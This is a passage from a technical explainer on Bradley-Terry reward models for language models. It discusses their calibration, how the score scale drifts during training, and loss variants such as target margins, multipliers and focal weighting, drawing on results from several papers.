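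This matters less when one answer is objectively wrong, as with the Go program that always returns 1. A preference probability near 1 is appropriate there, even if some annotators would miss the bug. On questions of style or tone, a benchmark label can't show whether the margin is too large.

Calibration is also specific to a population and a set of comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about language models that stand in for human annotators. Such a judge can be calibrated to a target group of people on one distribution of pairs and lose that calibration when researchers select different pairs to label. A reward model that is calibrated on the responses its developer tested can likewise be miscalibrated on responses from another source.

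### How calibrated reward models are

The most favourable evidence is still Anthropic's 2022 study, whose helpfulness models followed the logistic curve closely. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found a much larger error in an early open reward model, which OpenAssistant had built on the small language model DeBERTa. They tested it on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. To test it on unfamiliar text, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German and kept the original labels.

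| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did far more damage than unfamiliar prompts. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words to vary the size of the shift. When the summaries were moderately altered, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When they were heavily altered, confidence fell as well and calibration became excellent, better than on intact text. But it is unclear whether the original preference still holds for badly scrambled text, so this good calibration means little. The experiment covers one old model and artificial shifts, but it shows that calibration on familiar responses doesn't carry over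 to slightly unfamiliar ones.

More recent error figures look better, but they partly reflect selection or adjustment for good calibration. *RewardUQ* trained reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, on backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their ECE on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10. *RewardUQ* trained for one epoch and chose its settings using about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI models. It discarded settings with a validation ECE above 0.05 and ranked the rest by a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Several of the designs also penalize the weights or the scores. The results therefore show that developers can keep the error moderate if they select for it, but they are weak evidence about a plain Bradley-Terry run that nobody checked for calibration.

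*RewardUQ* shows a less clear pattern across model sizes. The small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were sure. The paper also attributes the larger models' diminishing gains on the combined score to greater overconfidence.

Thies and colleagues come closest to a survey of ordinary Bradley-Terry models. They evaluated all the models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that had been trained with that loss, leaving out two that used quantile regression because their outputs can't be read as Bradley-Terry scores. Each question has four responses, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, turns the four scores into four probabilities:

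P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The evaluation pools all four probabilities from every question into ten bins, which gives a smaller ECE than using the top choice alone. For example, suppose a model always gives one response 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and is right 70% of the time. Its top choices are overconfident by 0.27, but they make up only a quarter of the pooled predictions, so they contribute 0.0675 to the ECE. The other three-quarters are given 0.01 but are correct 10% of the time, which adds another 0.0675. The pooled ECE is 0.135, half the figure for the top choices. Calibration errors on RewardBench 2 are therefore not directly comparable with those on pairs.

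The formula in the appendix by Thies and colleagues also omits the exponentials, dividing each raw score by the sum of the four raw scores. Under that rule, adding 10 to every score would bring all four probabilities close to 25%, although the Bradley-Terry loss would not change. A negative score could produce a negative "probability". If the evaluation used the formula as printed, the reported errors were not computed from the probabilities that the loss trained.

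*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration on RewardBench, but its table does not test the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper's proposed reward model, which assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, had an ECE of 10.6%, and a version with extra training on quality labels reached 5.2%. The baseline had 26.7%, but the table lists it as plain Qwen-2.5-32B, a general language model. The paper uses a Bradley-Terry model of the same size elsewhere but does not include it in this comparison. The ECE calculation also groups ratings into "bad", "normal" and "good" and checks them against labels verified by GPT-4o and people, so it measures calibration about quality levels. The best version had been trained on labels with the same three levels.

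The new model does not remove the one-vote problem either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that its objective keeps moving the chosen response towards a rating of 9 and the rejected one towards 1. The fixed range prevents the scores from growing indefinitely, but with a hard label, the objective still never favors a smaller gap.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the lowest ECE among these studies, 2.76%, in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of user feedback from real conversations, using ordinal regression on four levels of satisfaction instead of preference pairs. ArmoRM, an established reward model, had an ECE of 8.81% on the same benchmark, RM-Bench. They measured both models after Platt scaling, which converts a score difference d into a probability σ(a·d + b). They fitted a and b on half the data and measured the ECE on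 the other half.

The fitted factor a corrects the scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make a one-tenth as large and leave the ECE unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that WildReward's margins are informative after rescaling, but not whether the raw margins were too large. In a separate check that needs no probabilities, Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half of them, and accuracy rose to 87%.

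Platt scaling is also a practical remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer wherever a system needs a real probability, for example to decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model. The layer needs held-out labels that measure the probability the system needs. A layer fitted to benchmark verdicts will reproduce the frequency of those verdicts, not the share of people who agree.

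*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibration" in another sense, comparing a response's score with its rank among other responses to the same prompt. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and scored them with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On most prompts the scores deviated clearly from the ranks, by amounts that varied with the prompt. The same score can therefore correspond to different ranks on different prompts. The preference probabilities could still be correct, because a model can match people's votes perfectly without its scores being evenly spaced.

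The measurements do not establish how overconfident a typical Bradley-Terry reward model is, because the studies differ in what they count as a prediction, which labels they use and whether they rescale the scores. The most direct test would be to collect many human votes on each pair and compare the vote share with σ(Δ), without rescaling the scores.

### If only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores matters. This argument applies fully when every margin is too large by the same factor, such as three. Best-of-N sampling then still returns the same answer, and dividing all the scores by three restores the probabilities.

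But uneven errors can change the order of the responses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a polite tone is truly worth 1.1 points and a correct fact 2 points. People would then prefer a blunt, correct answer to a polite, wrong one by 0.9 points. If the model has learned the right value for facts but inflated the value of tone to 3, it ranks the polite, wrong answer first by 1 point. The model would still correctly order every pair that differs only in tone, so the excessive margin on those pairs can seem harmless, but the inflated value causes a ranking error when tone and accuracy conflict.

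Wu and colleagues found a related problem in theory. Lengthening the weight vector alone would not change the classification error, but a model that fits noisy labels also learns a worse direction. For a class of problems in which only a few features matter, they prove that every linear model that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of examples. Increasing the data from a thousand examples to a million reduces this bound by only 29%. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially as the target error shrinks. These results are subject to the same limits as the calibration theorem when applied to reward models.

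Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2, but this doesn't show that correcting a model's margins would improve its ranking, and uniform rescaling certainly wouldn't. The correlation could arise automatically. If every model gave its top choice a probability near 0.99, each model's overconfidence would be about 0.99 minus its accuracy, so the most accurate model would be the best calibrated by definition.

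The correlation was strongest for safety questions and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two categories, so confidence can follow it, whereas in mathematics a small slip can make an otherwise good answer wrong. A reward model may rank such an answer only slightly below the correct one, and the narrow margin then understates how clear the difference is.

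## How the scale of the rewards drifts during training

A reward model's scores can change during training without changing the order of any pair. All the scores can rise or fall together, which changes the reward offset, or the gaps between them can widen, which changes the reward scale. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the offset, so it neither shifts the offset nor keeps it fixed. It does depend on the scale, and once the model orders every training pair correctly, increasing the scale always lowers the loss.

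The offset moves as a side effect of other learning. Both hidden states in a pair come from the same backbone, so one update can change both scores. It might raise the preferred score by 0.3 and lower the rejected score by only 0.1. The loss depends only on the margin, which grows by 0.4, but the average of the two scores also rises by 0.1. Such shifts can add up over many updates and can differ between prompts.

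### Why no scale is large enough

Suppose a model orders all its training pairs correctly, so that every margin Δᵢ is positive. If we multiply every score by c, the total loss and its derivative are

L(c) = −Σᵢ log σ(cΔᵢ)

dL/dc = −Σᵢ Δᵢ · σ(−cΔᵢ)

Every term in the second sum is positive, so the derivative is negative for every c. For a pair with a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the scores reduces it to 0.018. The loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches zero, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss.

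A wrongly ordered pair changes this, because its loss eventually grows in proportion to c. If all margins have the same size and the model orders a fraction a of the pairs correctly, the size that minimizes the loss is ln(a/(1 − a)), by the same calculation as for the vote share earlier.

| Share of training pairs in the right order | Margin size that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 |
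| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | no finite value |

The scale can drift upwards even when the data contain contradictory labels, because repeated passes let a large model fit more of those labels. Each gain in training accuracy raises the scale that best fits the training data. If training accuracy climbs from 75% to 99% while accuracy on new pairs stays at 75%, training pushes margins towards 4.60, although 1.10 would be right for new pairs.

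The best-fitting score gap for a single isolated comparison can also be infinite, regardless of the rest of the dataset. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once, and each option's score is a separate free parameter. The 1,000 comparisons keep the fitted gap between the first two options close to its true value. In the single comparison, the first option wins with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and either way the best-fitting gap is infinite. If the third option wins, it gets the highest score, so a policy that only maximises the score would choose it.

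More data does not necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted scores have an arbitrarily large expected loss with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, the chance that a comparison includes the third option is one divided by the number of comparisons. That option then appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse option wins that comparison in 27% of those cases, for a combined probability of about 10%.

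In a neural network, training on similar comparisons usually limits how far the reward gap in a single comparison grows. But the example shows that gaps based on a few unanimous votes can grow while gaps based on heavily split votes do not change. Dividing all the scores by one constant does not correct this uneven drift.

### How fast the margin grows

The gradient weight determines the speed. Take a single pair that always has the same label, and suppose that training adjusts its margin directly, in very small steps. In this limit, called gradient flow, the margin grows at a rate equal to the gradient weight:

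dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Moving the denominator to the left gives (1 + e^Δ) dΔ = dt, and integrating both sides gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + constant

If the margin starts at zero, the constant is 1, and reaching a margin Δ takes time Δ + e^Δ − 1.

| Margin reached | Total time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 152 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 15 | 3.3 million |

The margin takes about 152 units of time to grow from 0 to 5 and about 21,900 to grow from 5 to 10. Saturation slows the drift but never stops it, because the margin is close to ln t for large t. Training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the margin.

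In this simple case, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When only the score head is trained, the margin's growth rate is also proportional to the squared distance between the pair's hidden states, so a pair 10 units apart moves 100 times as fast as a pair 1 unit apart with the same margin. Late in training, this adds only ln 100, or about 4.6 points, to the margin. The difference in speed matters much more early on, because a margin near zero grows in proportion to time.

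The logarithmic pace depends on plain gradient descent. If the optimiser instead divided each gradient by its length, a single pair's margin would rise at a constant rate. Adam partly restores the step size after the gradients shrink, so it can make margins grow faster than in the table.

### Many pairs at once

The same logarithm appears when a linear model trains on many examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied datasets that some linear rule classifies without error. They proved that the weights under gradient descent follow

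w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In a reward model with a frozen backbone, w is the score head. The examples with the narrowest margins under ŵ have margins of exactly 1, so their margins grow like log t during training, as the margin of a single pair does.

If some vector w* orders every pair correctly, the weights never settle. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the examples, each multiplied by a negative number, so its dot product with w* is a sum of negative numbers. That sum can't be zero, so the gradient doesn't vanish at any finite weights. This holds for any optimiser, although Adam can approach a different direction.

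Saturation also explains which direction the weight vector approaches during gradient descent. As the weights grow, pairs with wide margins lose their influence on the gradient much faster than pairs with narrow margins. Eventually only the pairs with the narrowest margins have any real influence, and training turns the weight vector towards the direction that widens those margins most.

The weights turn towards their final direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the error in the direction shrinks as 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss falls as 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold but the error in the direction only halves. Fan and Szepesvári compare the known rates for the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by the length of the weights. The gap between it and its best possible value closes as 1/log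 t under gradient descent and as 1/t under normalised gradient descent, which removes the slowdown caused by saturation.

A tiny training loss therefore does not mean that the ranking has settled. The held-out loss can even rise while the direction is still improving, because the loss on a misranked held-out pair grows with the size of the weights. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero. Their reasoning suits clean labels, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that with noisy human votes, the final direction itself can be worse than an earlier one.

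### Where the growth happens in a language model

Fine-tuning the whole reward model changes both the score head and the hidden states, so the margin can grow in several ways. Hong and colleagues separate them by writing the margin as a product:

Δ = ‖u‖ · ‖h_w − h_l‖ · cos ψ

The first factor is the length of the head's weight vector, the second is the representation distance, and ψ is the angle between the head and the difference of the hidden states.

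They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of UltraFeedback responses, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The winner in each pair was chosen by ArmoRM, the gold reward model, which is a stronger scorer that stands in for human preference. Across four random seeds for each model, the head's length was still near its starting value of 1 after training. But in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the average representation distance grew throughout training. The distances also became more spread out, with a lengthening tail of pairs whose hidden states were very far apart.

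Hong and colleagues attribute the head's stability to its small gradient, which has size σ(−Δ)·‖h_w − h_l‖. The distance ‖h_w − h_l‖ is small at the start of training, and the weight σ(−Δ) is small later. The learning rate is probably another reason. For the 3-billion-parameter models, they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 128 pairs, which gives 400 updates per pass over the data. If the optimiser was Adam, each of the head's weights could move by only about 0.0012 per pass, compared with a typical starting size of about 0.02. The head's length could then change by well under 10% per pass, while small changes to billions of backbone weights can combine to move the hidden states much further. With a frozen backbone, any growth in the scale of the rewards would have to come from the head.

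Not all of this growth is scale drift. The margins start near zero, so they have to widen for the reward model to distinguish the preferred response from the other. ArmoRM also labels the same pair the same way every time, so a probability near 1 would be correct for these labels. The experiment shows where margins grow when the labels are consistent, but it doesn't measure how much of the growth would be excessive in a model trained on human votes.

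Two other results suggest that some of the growth was harmful. The range of hidden-state lengths differed between familiar data and data with new prompts or responses from new models, so the typical size of the scores can vary with the source of the text. Hong and colleagues also trained models using a loss with extra terms that push the preferred score up and the rejected score down. These models were consistently less accurate than those trained with the plain loss, but the extra terms also tie the scores to a fixed zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider margins.

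### Graded labels do not fix the scale

Annotators can record how much better one response is than another, but these grades do not fix the scale of the scores if the model also learns which score differences each grade covers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models by ordinal regression, which divides the possible score differences into intervals, such as one for "slightly better" and the next for "better". The model learns the thresholds between these intervals together with the scores.

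They prove that this loss has the same problem as the plain one. If every training example falls in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any c greater than 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no finite optimum exists. A label determines which interval a score difference belongs in, but not how wide that interval is.

Afsharrad and colleagues also plotted the thresholds while training Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons with seven grades. The thresholds settled when they were penalized but otherwise grew throughout the run, the outermost ones most. The plot is consistent with the theorem but can't confirm that the thresholds grow without limit, since slow movement towards a large finite value would look the same. The theorem also requires the model to place every training example correctly, which is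 hard when the examples are human judgments with seven possible grades.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Drift causes problems whenever a developer compares raw scores. If the scale grows between two checkpoints, a rule such as "keep responses that score above 2" will keep a different share, even if the ranking is the same. A larger average margin on a test set doesn't show that the later checkpoint is better.

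Score ranges can differ widely between reward models. The paper that introduced the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (2025) examined whether reward models favour text from the language models they are built on, using responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. To account for the differences in range, the researchers converted the scores to ranks within each prompt before comparing them.

The problem is harder to avoid in an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that each member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, which makes the median and the minimum meaningless. Suppose three members add −5, 0 and 5, and their scores otherwise differ by only a point or so. The minimum is then always the first member's score and the median is always the second's, so in each case the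 other two members have no influence. Averaging avoids this because the constants shift the average score of every response to the prompt equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres the pair on zero. The penalty doesn't constrain the scale, since scores of 1 and −1 have the same sum as 10 and −10. An ensemble member with a large scale can therefore still dominate the average. If two members prefer response A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 4 points, the average favours B by 0.67 points. The third member might be more certain, or its scale might have drifted further.

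A comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues shows how scale can affect a reported result. They trained a plain Bradley-Terry model and an ordinal model with the same backbone on HelpSteer2, then tested both on RewardBench.

| Result on RewardBench | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin of those errors | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest margin of an error | about 20 | below 2.5 |

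They describe the drop in the average as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but the models measure margins in different units. A penalty on the ordinal model's thresholds limited its scale, while the plain model had no such limit, so a gap of 0.5 could be a strong preference in the ordinal model. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical margin on correctly ordered pairs. The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale. The plain model's largest error is alarming even without the comparison, since a margin of 20 in the wrong direction implies odds of about 485 million to one against the better response.

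Putting reward models on a common scale would not remove every difference between them, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On summaries and helpfulness dialogues, the standard deviation in accuracy was below one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

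### What limits the drift in practice

Without a finite optimum, the margins would keep growing if training never ended, but real runs are short. While margins are small, they grow roughly in proportion to the learning rate and the number of steps, so halving either roughly halves the margin. Once the margins are wide, halving the training time under gradient descent lowers them by only about 0.7. A short run or a small learning rate therefore limits drift mainly because training ends before the margins become wide.

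*RewardBench 2* varied both settings in an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on about 270,000 preferences labelled by GPT-4o. The table gives the average benchmark score.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the highest learning rate, every additional epoch made the model worse. At the two lower rates, a second epoch improved the score by about three points, so stopping after one epoch to control the scale could reduce accuracy. These scores measure only the order of the responses, not how far the margins grew. But the decline at the highest rate suggests overfitting, and when a model fits its training labels better than it predicts new ones, the loss favours margins that are too wide.

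Contradictory labels limit the scale more directly. If 5% of otherwise predictable labels are wrong and the model can't memorise them, the margin that minimises the loss is about 2.9. The limit disappears if the model fits the wrong labels too, or if the developer removes disagreements from the dataset. A fixed scorer such as ArmoRM doesn't give the same pair conflicting labels, so a reward model that learns to reproduce its labels can keep widening the margins for as long as training continues.

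## Margin terms and pair weights

By changing the loss, a developer can make well-separated pairs keep teaching for longer, or move the training effort to other pairs. Two common changes attach an extra number m to each pair. One subtracts m from the reward margin, and the other multiplies the loss by m:

Target margin: −log σ(Δ − m), with gradient weight σ(m − Δ)

Multiplier: −m · log σ(Δ), with gradient weight m · σ(−Δ)

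Focal weighting does the opposite and shrinks the gradients of easy pairs further. The table compares the gradient weights, with both the target margin and the multiplier set to m = 3. The focal column uses the formula of InternLM2, a family of Chinese language models from 2024.

| Reward margin Δ | Plain loss | Target margin | Multiplier | Focal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.73 |
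| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.0000036 |

### What a target margin does to the scores

A target margin of m shifts the weight curve m points to the right. With m = 3, a pair at Δ = 5 has a weight of 0.12, about 18 times its weight of 0.0067 under the plain loss. The weight still falls to 0.0067, but only at Δ = 8.

The scores therefore spread further apart. Under gradient flow, a pair that starts with a score gap of zero reaches a gap of Δ at time t = Δ + e^(Δ−m) − e^(−m). With m = 3, the gap reaches 5 in about 12 units of time, compared with 152 under the plain loss. Late in training the gap is close to m + ln t, so it ends up about 3 points wider than under the plain loss. Multiplying the pair's weight by 3 instead triples the speed, which late in training adds ln 3, or 1.1 points.

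The word "target" is slightly misleading, because training on a hard label keeps widening the reward margin Δ after it reaches m. At Δ = m, the gradient weight is still 0.5.

A target margin can cause overconfidence even when the data contain every dissenting vote. Suppose again that 75% of people prefer response A, and that every vote carries the same m. The average gradient is zero when

0.75 · σ(m − Δ) = 0.25 · σ(m + Δ)

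| Target margin m | Where training settles (Δ) | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

The distortion matters less if m is close to zero on contested pairs and large only where nearly everyone agrees, because those pairs should have a wide margin anyway. With m = 3, a pair that people split 99–1 settles at a probability of 99.95%, which is less than one percentage point too high. A target margin can add information about preference strength, but only if m reflects how much people actually agree.

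A multiplier m leaves the calibrated margin at 1.10 if m is the same for both sides' votes. If the majority calls A "much better" (m = 3) and the minority calls B "slightly better" (m = 1), the weighted votes are 2.25 for A and 0.25 for B. Training then moves the margin to ln 9 = 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% probability that A is preferred.

Postponing saturation also temporarily reduces the influence of wrong labels. In the earlier batch of 100 pairs, with margins of +5 and −5, the five mislabelled pairs supplied 89% of the summed gradient weight. A target margin of 3 raises the combined weight of the 95 correct pairs from 0.64 to 11.3 but barely changes the weight of the mislabelled pairs, so their share falls to 31%. Once the margins reach +8 and −8, their share returns to 89%. Using the same multiplier for every pair doesn't change the share.

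### Focal weighting

Focal weighting comes from image recognition, where easy background examples can swamp the few difficult ones. InternLM2's version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by

(1 − 2 · max(0, p − ½))²

where p = σ(Δ). The factor is 1 for any misranked pair and falls towards zero as the model becomes confident in the labelled order. At Δ = 5, the gradient weight is about 1/1,900 of its value under the plain loss.

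Focal weighting slows scale drift considerably. Late in training, running ten times as long adds only about 0.8 points to a pair's margin, compared with 2.3 under the plain loss. When annotators disagree about a pair, focal weighting also makes the model underconfident. If they split 90–10, the model settles at a probability of about 80% for the majority's choice.

Focal weighting also increases exposure to label errors. In the batch above, the five mislabelled pairs would supply more than 99.9% of the summed weight. The method is therefore better suited to clean labels with many easy pairs than to noisy human votes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a RewardBench score of 90.2 for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, but the models in that comparison differ in data and size, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

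### Margins from human grades

In 2023, Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models with a target margin m, which was larger when annotators had judged the preferred response much better. The team noticed that the margin pushed the scores towards the extremes, as the formula predicts. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 a year later because it helped less as the data grew.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared the plain loss, the target margin and the multiplier on the same data. Three to five annotators graded each pair, and the researchers converted "slightly better", "better" and "much better" into m = 1, 2 and 3. They averaged the three most similar grades and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged to a tie, which left 6,766 training pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one epoch, either directly or after first training it to predict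 helpfulness ratings. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench.

| Starting point | Plain loss | Target margin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model (93.0) | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The second row starts from the helpfulness model, and only the multiplier improved on it. Extrapolating the improved model's weights further in the direction of training raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time.

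Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing loss values. If the model correctly prefers a response by 1 point and the annotators called it much better, the target-margin loss is 2.13 and the multiplied loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from that prediction. The pair's own gradient can't do this, because it always widens the margin in the labelled order. The gradient weights are also similar, at 0.88 for the target-margin loss and 0.81 for the multiplied loss.

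The two losses differ much more on serious mistakes. When the model is wrong by 3 points about a pair with m = 3, the target margin gives the pair a weight of 0.998 and the multiplier gives it 2.86. A target margin cannot raise a weight above 1, so a badly misranked pair counts about the same whether annotators saw a slight difference or a large one. The multiplier lets clear cases count up to three times as much. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more errors on slight preferences, which have the smallest multiplier. Giving these pairs less relative weight is a plausible advantage over the plain loss.

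The measured differences are small, though. For each loss, the team saved several checkpoints and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which favours lucky runs. It also retrained its best pre-extrapolation multiplier model without the 42 prompts (about 0.4%) that overlapped with RewardBench, and the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop may reflect the overlap or chance, but it is larger than the target margin's gain of 0.3. When Wang and colleagues tried the same three losses in DPO, the scores on the Arena Hard benchmark were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way.

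*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* found a modest benefit from a target margin in role-play, using 31,000 examples labeled good, normal or bad. On the paper's own test of 500 questions, the margin raised the overall score from 63.5 to 64.2. With an equal amount of general preference data added, the margin raised the score from 66.3 to 67.9.

### Margins that the model sets itself

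Grades cost money to collect, and many datasets have none. Two methods from 2025 instead compute m during training from quantities the reward model already produces.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want a larger margin for pairs that the model finds hard. They compare every preferred response i in a batch with every rejected response j, including those written for other prompts, and assign each combination a cost:

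C_ij = γ · S_ij + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(r_i − r_j))

Here S_ij is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states and γ is 0.5 in the best setting. The cost C_ij is high when the two responses have similar hidden states and the model gives them similar scores. An optimal-transport calculation matches the preferred responses with the rejected ones at the lowest total cost, and it may split each response among several partners. The margin of pair i is the cost of its matches, m_i = Σ_j T_ij C_ij, where T_ij is the share that the calculation assigns to the match between preferred response i and rejected response j.

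The formula doesn't fully serve its purpose. The plan minimises total cost, so it avoids high-cost matches, and the cost of matching a preferred response with the near-identical rejected response in its own pair is among the highest. A hard pair's margin can therefore come mostly from easy comparisons with responses to other prompts. Those comparisons also depend on each prompt's arbitrary reward offset.

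The size of the margin, m, is also odd. No cost can exceed 1, and the paper defines the plan so that the shares for each response add up to 1/N in a batch of N pairs. In a batch of 64, m would be at most 0.016, too small to matter. Even if the code rescales the shares to add up to 1, m cannot exceed 1. A simpler variant in the same paper adds up the costs without shares, so its margins could reach the tens. Yet both variants learned faster than the baselines on 40,000 pairs from Skywork, a curated preference dataset, and passed 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch. The size of m therefore seems unlikely to explain both results.

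The reported gains are large. With Gemma-2b-it and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open preference datasets, the RewardBench average rose from 64.5 to 73.2. (The paper prints 74.1, but its four category scores average 73.2.) A constant margin of 1 reached 66.1. Li and colleagues also trained on 20,000 Skywork pairs with 20% label noise and averaged the accuracy over three other test sets:

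| Loss | Average accuracy with 20% label noise |
|---|---|
| Plain | 72.4% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 74.0% |
| APLOT | 76.2% |

A benefit with noisy labels fits the batch calculation above, in which a margin dilutes the influence of wrong labels. But most of the benefit came from one test set, HHH-Alignment, where accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.8%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only 192 pairs, which would make the gain about 17 pairs. On the larger Unified-Feedback test, accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

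APLOT also did well when its scores guided a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the gold reward model's score kept rising up to N = 405 with APLOT, whereas it levelled off or declined with several baselines. A language model that averaged 55.7 on nine benchmarks before PPO averaged 58.6 after PPO with APLOT's reward model and 56.9 with Skywork's own.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use the reward model's ability to generate text. They keep its next-token layer and set

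m = (language-model loss on the rejected response) − (language-model loss on the preferred response)

The margin m is positive and raises the pair's gradient weight when the model assigns a higher likelihood to the preferred response, and is negative and lowers the weight when the rejected response is more likely. For a pair with equal scores, m = 2 gives a weight of 0.88 and m = −2 gives 0.12. The method therefore gives less weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the language model's likelihoods, which helps if those labels are wrong and hurts if they correct a real mistake. The formula sums the loss over all tokens, so a longer rejected response would get a larger margin unless the code averages instead. An additional term trains the model to keep predicting text well, so that m stays meaningful.

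Fang and colleagues developed the method for role-play. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs for each of two qualities and measured agreement with human labels.

| Training method | Knowledge of the character | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and text prediction | 68.6% | 66.4% |

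On unfamiliar characters, the plain model reached 50.8% and 52.0%, about as good as guessing. It had trained for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which may have been a bad setting for so little data.

The general-purpose test, on 80,000 Skywork pairs, has a stronger baseline. Fang and colleagues also tried margins that GPT-4o had assigned to the pairs.

| Source of m | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
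|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Language-model losses | 90.5 | 68.1 |

The method raised the Reasoning score on RewardBench from 88.0 to 94.8 but lowered the mathematics score on JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions, from 85.7 to 75.0. The text-prediction term may also account for part of the improvement, since the experiment did not include a version with that term but without the margin.

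The methods differ in which pairs they give a large m. Human grades assign it to pairs with obvious differences, APLOT is designed to assign it to pairs with subtle ones, and ChARM assigns it to pairs where the language model's preference already matches the label. If all of them help, the benefit may come less from choosing the right pairs than from keeping gradients large for longer, which any positive margin does.

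### Dividing by representation distance

NormBT, the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, leaves the logistic factor alone and corrects the second factor in the gradient, the distance between a pair's hidden states. It multiplies each pair's loss by

w = μ / (‖h_w − h_l‖ + ε)

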